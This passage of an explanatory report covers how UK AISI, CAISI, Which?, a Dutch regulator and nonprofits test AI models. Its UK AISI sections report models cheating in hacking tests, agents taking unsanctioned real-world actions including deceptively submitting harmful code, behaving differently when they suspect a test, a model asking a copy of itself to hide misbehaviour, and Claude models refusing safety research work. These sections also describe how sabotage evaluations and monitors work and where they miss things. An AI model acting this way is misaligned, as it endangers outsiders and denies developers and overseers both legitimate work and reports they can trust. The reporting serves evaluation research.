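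CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, and NIST's director took over temporarily while the administration debated its policy on AI oversight, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Tests of American models

The US government has published tests focused mainly on American models. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart reported on joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

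NIST's list of updates, whose latest entries use the center's new name, CAISSI, shows no such report since 2025. The list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it is incomplete, but every evaluation of named models that it does show from this period is mainly about a Chinese one. American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The first announcement gave R1-0528's rate of responding to harmful requests as 94 per cent but combined the American models into a single figure, so readers could not tell which of them had done worst.

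The government may know much more than it has published. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced American models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

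Some secrecy is reasonable before a model is released, because the company needs time to correct faults and publishing a weakness could help attackers. These reasons weaken once the model is on sale. A judge accepted some of the Veterans Administration's reasons for withholding its hearing-aid scores, but only after the agency had explained them in court.

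## UK AISI reports on how named models behave

UK AISI mostly tests American models, though it has done some work on Chinese ones, including the joint report on Kimi K3. It reports how often named American models refuse work, break the rules of a task or act against people outside the task. CAISI has rarely published such figures.

### From colours to names

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. AISI (2024) reported, for example, that the most capable models had solved more than half of a set of hacking puzzles meant for high-school students. Readers could compare the models but not identify them, because AISI labelled them only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow), according to Longterm Wiki. Developers therefore did not have to answer for their models' results, and customers could not use the results to avoid a particular model.

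Late that year, UK AISI began naming models, in joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* contrasted these two detailed evaluations with UK AISI's tests of 22 unnamed models, which found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. UK AISI does not appear to have explained the change. Each report covered a single new model, so a code name would have hidden very little.

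UK AISI still does not always identify the models it reports on. In December 2026 it reported on a model it called DERWENT without disclosing the developer, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If DERWENT is not yet on sale, buyers do not need its real name for now, but they will once it is.

### Whether a coding assistant would sabotage research

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. AI companies increasingly use such models as research assistants, and an assistant that secretly did safety work badly could make later models more dangerous.

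Each model played a coding assistant inside an AI company. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests with Petri, an auditing tool published by Anthropic. It wrote the user's messages and invented the output of every command that the tested model issued. The researchers built each scenario from four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just better at mathematics
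- the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the work would alter the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

An automated grader flagged a few runs as sabotage. Researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but warned that their test would miss a model that sabotaged work only when it was very confident of not being caught.

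Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, however, often refused to help. They objected to some of the research, arguing for example that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or argued that humans should make changes that affected a model's training. Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 hardly ever. The purpose of the research mattered much more than whether it would alter the tested model itself, which made no overall difference. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the models were protecting themselves.

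The test procedure also affected the refusals. The researchers used Sonnet 4.5 to run the tests and told it that its goal was to find misbehaviour, and it sometimes made innocent tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a plan to have the model solve homework problems instead of teaching. When the tester did not have that instruction, the Sonnet 4.5 being tested refused less often and Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

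Scoring was complicated too, because the model running the test could rewind a conversation after a refusal and try another approach. If the tested model refuses twice and then cooperates on the third attempt, its refusal rate is zero if the tester counts only the last attempt, 100 per cent if any refusal counts, and 67 per cent if the tester averages all three. Souly and colleagues defined all three measures and labelled which one they used, which readers need to know to compare the rates with anyone else's.

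### Cheating in hacking tests

In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compared how often five models broke the rules in tests of hacking ability. In these tests a model has to find a hidden flag, and the rules limit which systems it may attack and how. UK AISI counted as cheating any action outside the task or against the rules that the model used as a shortcut to its goal. For example, models searched the internet for answers or attacked computers that were not the target. Nobody had prompted them to cheat, and UK AISI does not assume that they intended to deceive.

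Another AI model checked the record of each run for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the resulting rates but gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475. The other counts in the table are calculated from 475 runs per model, an assumption that fits the published percentages.

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
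|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

The intervals show how much each rate could vary by chance if the runs are independent. The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-5.4 this is √(0.141 × 0.859 ÷ 475), or 1.6 percentage points, and for Mythos Preview it is 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(1.6² + 1.2²), or 2.0 points. The observed difference of 6.3 points is more than three times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

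Most of the other differences are much less certain. Five models make ten pairs, so one or two differences may look significant by chance. Only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview remains significant after correcting for this. The differences between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol (1.5 points) and between the two Claude models (1.3 points) could easily be chance. The Decoder's statement that Mythos Preview "cheats the least" is therefore true of the sample but may not be true of the models in general.

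The result is clearer when the models are grouped by developer. OpenAI's three models cheated in 12.7 per cent of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4 per cent, a difference of more than three standard errors. The data support the conclusion that OpenAI's models cheated more often on these tasks, but not a ranking of all five models.

Even this conclusion assumes that the runs are independent. If the 475 runs include many attempts at the same few tasks, one badly worded task could produce a cluster of violations, and the true uncertainty would probably be larger. UK AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical method for data grouped in this way.

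The automated monitor may also have missed a larger share of the cheating by some models than by others, which could make the comparison between them wrong. It read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, but UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87 per cent of its cheating cases. UK AISI therefore treats all the rates as lower bounds.

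UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and inferred that training methods mattered more. The inference is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

Asking the models directly could not replace monitoring them, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some considered whether an action would break the rules, then took it anyway.

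In one test that was not part of the comparison of rates, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into UK AISI's own test systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. It was the most serious episode in the study, but UK AISI did not name the model in its account.

### The incident of July 2026

A week after UK AISI published that study, its security team noticed unusual data leaving another hacking test. UK AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence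 of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures suggest rates of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. The table shows that Mythos 5 could behave this way but gives only a rough idea of how often it would.

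UK AISI acknowledged that its "design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. To measure the most the models could do, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and admitted it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

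This account is franker than those manufacturers or testers usually gave in the older disputes. *Consumer Reports* also had outside experts examine its failed car-seat tests, but its mistake had unfairly damaged products. UK AISI's mistakes exposed strangers to risk. The finding about Mythos 5 was still partly valid because the model chose the actions.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quoted neither company. Anthropic later published its own analysis. It had also investigated similar incidents in its own tests and found that Mythos 5 was biased towards treating real targets as simulated. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were. It is hard to believe that UK AISI staged a stunt, because it had to admit several errors and interrupt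 its own work.

UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with these changes.

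### How suspicion changes the results

UK AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real person.

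| Model | Runs | Runs that reached the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models appear to have behaved much better from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

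An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, but breaks it in 10 per cent of other runs. If it is suspicious in 36 per cent of runs, the measured rate is 6.4 per cent. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent, the rate falls to 1 per cent, even though its behaviour in ordinary use is unchanged. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

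In the April case study, Souly and colleagues had tried to measure this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness, by counting how often each model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures count only how often a model mentioned a possible test, so they may not match how often it believed it was in one. A model may raise the possibility and dismiss it, or suspect a test and write nothing. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. In the later study, Mythos 5 identified the purpose of the test in 45 per cent of cases when asked, far more often than it had raised the subject unprompted.

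The researchers also gave the models pairs of records, one from a simulated test and one from real use of Claude by UK AISI's staff, and asked which was the test. When both showed ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, so the simulation was fairly realistic. The models did much better when the test included an opportunity for sabotage, because the sensitive request suggested a test. Making the simulated computer output more realistic would not remove this clue, since a test of sabotage has to include something worth sabotaging.

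Suspicion can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would avoid if it believed it could hurt someone, so Astra's rate of 32 per cent could be too high. UK AISI nevertheless advises testers to take such behaviour seriously. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and acted against them, and OpenAI has found that in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, models reason that they are in a simulation.

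Mythos 5's excuses were often poor. For example, it inferred that a programmer must be fictional because their project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers use. When the researchers added facts showing that the target was a real outsider, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm, but continued the attack when it returned to the task. A tester who relied on questionnaires would therefore have rated this model much too highly. In 3 of 25 runs, it attacked despite an explicit instruction in its notes not to.

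### Access by agreement

UK AISI could not have done most of this work without the developers' help. Järviniemi and colleagues ran every model with its hacking filters off and read its full reasoning, neither of which an ordinary customer can do. UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", and has also made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 showed how fragile this access is. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI before releasing it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The release came only a month after the incident report had made Mythos 5 look bad, but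 the timing alone does not show that Anthropic was retaliating, and the company worked closely with UK AISI on the later investigation.

On 25 September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason for an American review first: "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

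The American government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1, and it received Mythos 5.2 before release. For the few weeks of the interruption, a foreign government could largely decide which new models a British public body examined. None of the older product testers depended on another country in this way.

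### What developers saw and what they changed

American law and Stiftung Warentest's rules both specify what a manufacturer can see before publication. It is much less clear what UK AISI shows AI developers. Souly and colleagues do not state whether Anthropic or OpenAI reviewed the case study, although UK AISI had described the work on the Claude models as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". UK AISI does not mention a review in its July report on cheating either. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the companies had a chance to correct mistakes or ask for gentler wording.

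The investigation of Mythos 5 was more transparent. A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the complete records, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. UK AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings but published separate analyses. UK AISI also agreed to share the records with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. These arrangements gave Anthropic something close to advance notice and gave outsiders a way to check both accounts.

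Some evidence suggests that models changed after UK AISI reported a problem. UK AISI first described the Claude models' refusals in November 2025. In April 2026 it found that two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused to help with safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules, from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. The government says the institute worked constructively with companies to strengthen these safeguards.

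None of this shows how much UK AISI contributed. Anthropic had its own reasons to fix a coding assistant that refused its customers' work, and every developer wants stronger safeguards. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades audit, they could at least compare the named companies with two that the first audit had left out. UK AISI has no such comparison group. It could create one by publishing some weaknesses immediately and reporting others only to the developers, but few people would want it to withhold findings for an experiment.

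### Testing a model or a product

A customer usually gets a model inside a product, with instructions from the company, a particular set of tools, and filters that block some requests. UK AISI often tests the model in a different set-up. It notes in its incident report that the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it tested are not commercially available. Critics can reasonably object that such a result is weak evidence of how the chatbot or coding assistant that people buy behaves.

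The objection applies most strongly to rates. The 60 per cent rate for Mythos 5 comes from difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, with the filters off. It gives no reason to expect the model to attack an outsider in even 1 per cent of ordinary office tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about ability: it is unclear how far success in one setting will carry over to another.

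Some behaviour does carry over to ordinary use, however. While preparing the April case study, one of UK AISI's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in an ordinary chat to tidy up text describing the test scenarios. It refused because the research involved deception. Another researcher met a similar refusal in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Two anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

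Tests without filters are also directly relevant to some users, because AI companies and their partners run models internally with fewer restrictions than the public gets. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened in such settings. Many products can use the same model, so a fault in it may affect all of them, including those from small firms that will never test for it.

For everyone else, UK AISI could run the same scenarios on the public version and publish both rates. The difference would show how much protection the filters provide, and if it were small, buyers should not rely on them.

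## Consumer bodies and regulators that test chatbots

UK AISI depends on developers for most of its access and often tests models with their filters off. A consumer body needs no one's permission to test a chatbot already on sale. Its staff open the chatbot in a browser, type questions a customer might ask and grade the answers.

### Forty questions for six assistants

In September 2025 the British consumer association Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. The questions fell into four groups (money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel), and each group included one with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes a question about how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance for this tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break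 the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake.

The testers used a virtual computer that they could reset to the same state between runs, as Which? explained when it published the results that November. Experts, including staff from the association's money and legal helplines, marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covered warnings, such as advice to see a doctor.

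In 2026 Which? ran a smaller test on the free versions of five tools. It chose 15 personal finance questions from search trends.

| Tool | 2025: 40 questions, four subjects | 2026: 15 questions, money only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

Perplexity dropped from first place to joint last, but the two tests used different questions and slightly different criteria, so this does not show that it got worse. Small gaps within each test are also unreliable. If a tool's marks varied by about 20 points from one question to the next, its average over 40 questions would have a standard error of about 3 points (20 ÷ √40), which is as large as the gap between first and fourth place in 2025. Meta AI was 16 points behind the leader, a gap that is much harder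 to explain by chance.

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions in 2025. Which? scaled the score up and treated it as comparable with the other tools' scores. This is fair only if the missing 12 questions were no harder than the rest. Comparing all six tools on the same 28 questions would have avoided the problem.

The 2026 test gave accuracy only 20 of the 100 marks for each answer, so a completely inaccurate answer could still score 80. But ranking the tools by accuracy alone gives the same order as ranking them by total score.

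Which? printed the companies' replies beside the results. Google objected in 2026 that 15 queries were not a representative sample. This is a good argument against the ranking, but it does not excuse individual errors, such as ChatGPT recommending a savings product that did not exist, or Copilot and AI Overviews quoting outdated capital gains tax rates. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search switched on. A careful user might switch it on, but many people never change a setting, so a test would ideally cover ChatGPT with and without search.

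### A regulator tests voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority went further than a consumer association normally would, because it is part of the state and published its chatbot test results eight days before a general election. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) explain in *Fact check* that the authority wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, and asked for voting advice. It then compared the advice with the results of two established Dutch voting guides, which match a voter's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' positions.

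The chatbots put either the far-right Freedom Party or the Labour-Green Left alliance first in 56 per cent of cases. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared this with opinion polls, in which the two parties had 20 and 16 per cent of the vote. That comparison understates how far off the chatbots were, because parliament had 15 parties and each had the same number of profiles. A chatbot that matched every profile to its own party would have put these two first in only about 13 per cent of cases. Some parties have similar programmes, and no guide would match every profile perfectly, but this cannot explain a figure four times as high. The chatbots hardly ever suggested some smaller parties, even to voters whose stated views matched theirs.

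Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the share was above 80 per cent for one chatbot. If all four chatbots handled the same number of cases, the other three averaged about 48 per cent. The combined figure is therefore a poor guide to any single product.

Joost van der Burgt, the project manager, thought the cause was that the models predict likely words, so a voter on the left gets the best-known left-wing party. He wanted chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they already refuse to help with improvised weapons. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quoted no reply from the four companies. There was so little time before the vote that a company could hardly have changed its product, or the authority corrected a mistake, but an earlier test would have missed much of the campaign.

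The companies do not seem to have followed van der Burgt's suggestion quickly. According to a blog post by the software vendor Beeble, the authority tested five chatbots before the 2026 municipal elections and found that they were still recommending parties. Fewer than 1 per cent of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large share of the vote in Dutch towns.

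### The American election test and the developer interface

The largest recent test of this kind took place before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covers 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which come from real searches.

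In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or incorrect fact. These included the 5.9 per cent of all answers that could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was about 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude, 25 per cent for Copilot and 10 per cent for ChatGPT. The platforms gave no usable answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

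Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. The researchers had run part of the test through Claude's API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Anthropic said some safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the public website and found them comparable.

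The objection is plausible, because Anthropic adds default instructions on its website and had recently changed them to improve answers to requests for voting advice. Whether the nonprofit's reply is good enough depends on how many answers it compared. Suppose Claude was wrong in 33 per cent of answers through the API and 20 per cent on the website. With 50 answers from each, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so the testers could easily have missed a real gap of 13 points. With 200 from each, they would probably have found it.

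In early 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces (APIs). Some of the organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the public chatbots might answer differently, but pointed out that many other services use the same APIs. A voter who uses one of those services may not be protected by the safeguards on the developer's own website. API results are therefore useful, but tables should label them as API results.

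NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots for voting advice while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five refused at first. Telling them the voter was in a hurry got around most refusals, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. None gave the independent a list.

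OpenAI called this experiment unrepresentative because it was designed to elicit a particular response. Anthropic said such requests were rare. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations. That is a fair reason not to treat NPR's lists as typical, but it does not excuse the errors about deadlines, because conversations about elections or voting in general were about 50 times as common.

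A test that only counts incorrect statements can miss important omissions. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions even as their accuracy improved. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six models and counted completeness as part of accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that companies act on such tests. Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The German group AlgorithmWatch went further in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, where it claimed that its research had substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German in 2024. If so, the improvement did not extend to questions about American voting rules, on which a quarter of Copilot's answers were still wrong two years later.

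### Crash tests paid for by the makers

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films and games for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute plans to probe the AI products that children use, publish guides for families and write tests that companies can run on their own models. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, says the institute is modelled on crash-test ratings and describes its work as "evaluation, not regulation". Reed argues that state AI institutes concentrate on national security and leave children's safety largely to others.

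Insurers, not carmakers, pay for the American crash tests that Reed cites. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the Youth AI Safety Institute started with $20 million a year from backers that include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media says funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research.

The institute has good reasons to take money from companies. Testing complex products that may change every week is expensive, and parents may not pay enough to cover it. Charities such as the Walton Family Foundation also contribute, so the institute might survive if one company withdrew. Common Sense Media hopes its industry connections will encourage companies to build its standards into their own tests.

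But a company can have influence without a formal say if the institute has to ask it for money again next year. Staff may avoid a harsh rating without anyone telling them to. A good rating for Claude or ChatGPT will also look suspicious even if the product deserves it, and a competitor with a poor rating can point to the list of funders. Consumers Union refused manufacturers' money partly to avoid these problems. The promise of non-interference would be more convincing if the companies had paid a lump sum they could not take back, like the endowment that eventually freed Stiftung Warentest from its annual government grant.

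Companies that receive the institute's tests could also train their models to pass them, so the institute will need other questions that it keeps private.

### When the company has to approve the report

A company can also gain influence over an evaluator by means other than money. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report.

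METR explained the arrangement at the top of the report and in a footnote. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said this review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on information not yet public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

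In the published report, METR said it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The report's publication suggests that OpenAI did not use its power to suppress bad news in this case, but it cannot show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's restraint, whereas Which? could publish its findings even if the companies objected.

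In return, METR got access that no customer has. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual restrictions, and let METR read its raw reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A tester with an ordinary account might never have learned of these incidents.

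Examining cheating also changed how METR interpreted its main capability test. This test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, but a tester that saw only the final answers might have reported the higher one as a remarkable result.

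Testers who use ordinary accounts also find faults that come from the product around the model. When Which? asked about tax refunds in 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms known for high fees alongside the free government service. In 2026, when asked about selling a house quickly, Copilot responded with a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash. Tests of the model alone could miss both problems. A routine tax question also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, unlike a scenario built around sabotage.

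A clean browser also has a disadvantage, since few customers use one. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes MIT research into how answers differ from person to person. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If the differences are large, a single account cannot represent the public, so a consumer body would need many accounts with different histories, or volunteers who share their own conversations.

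Grading answers also does not show whether people believe them. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* instead tested how using AI to find political information affected what people in Britain knew about the issues.
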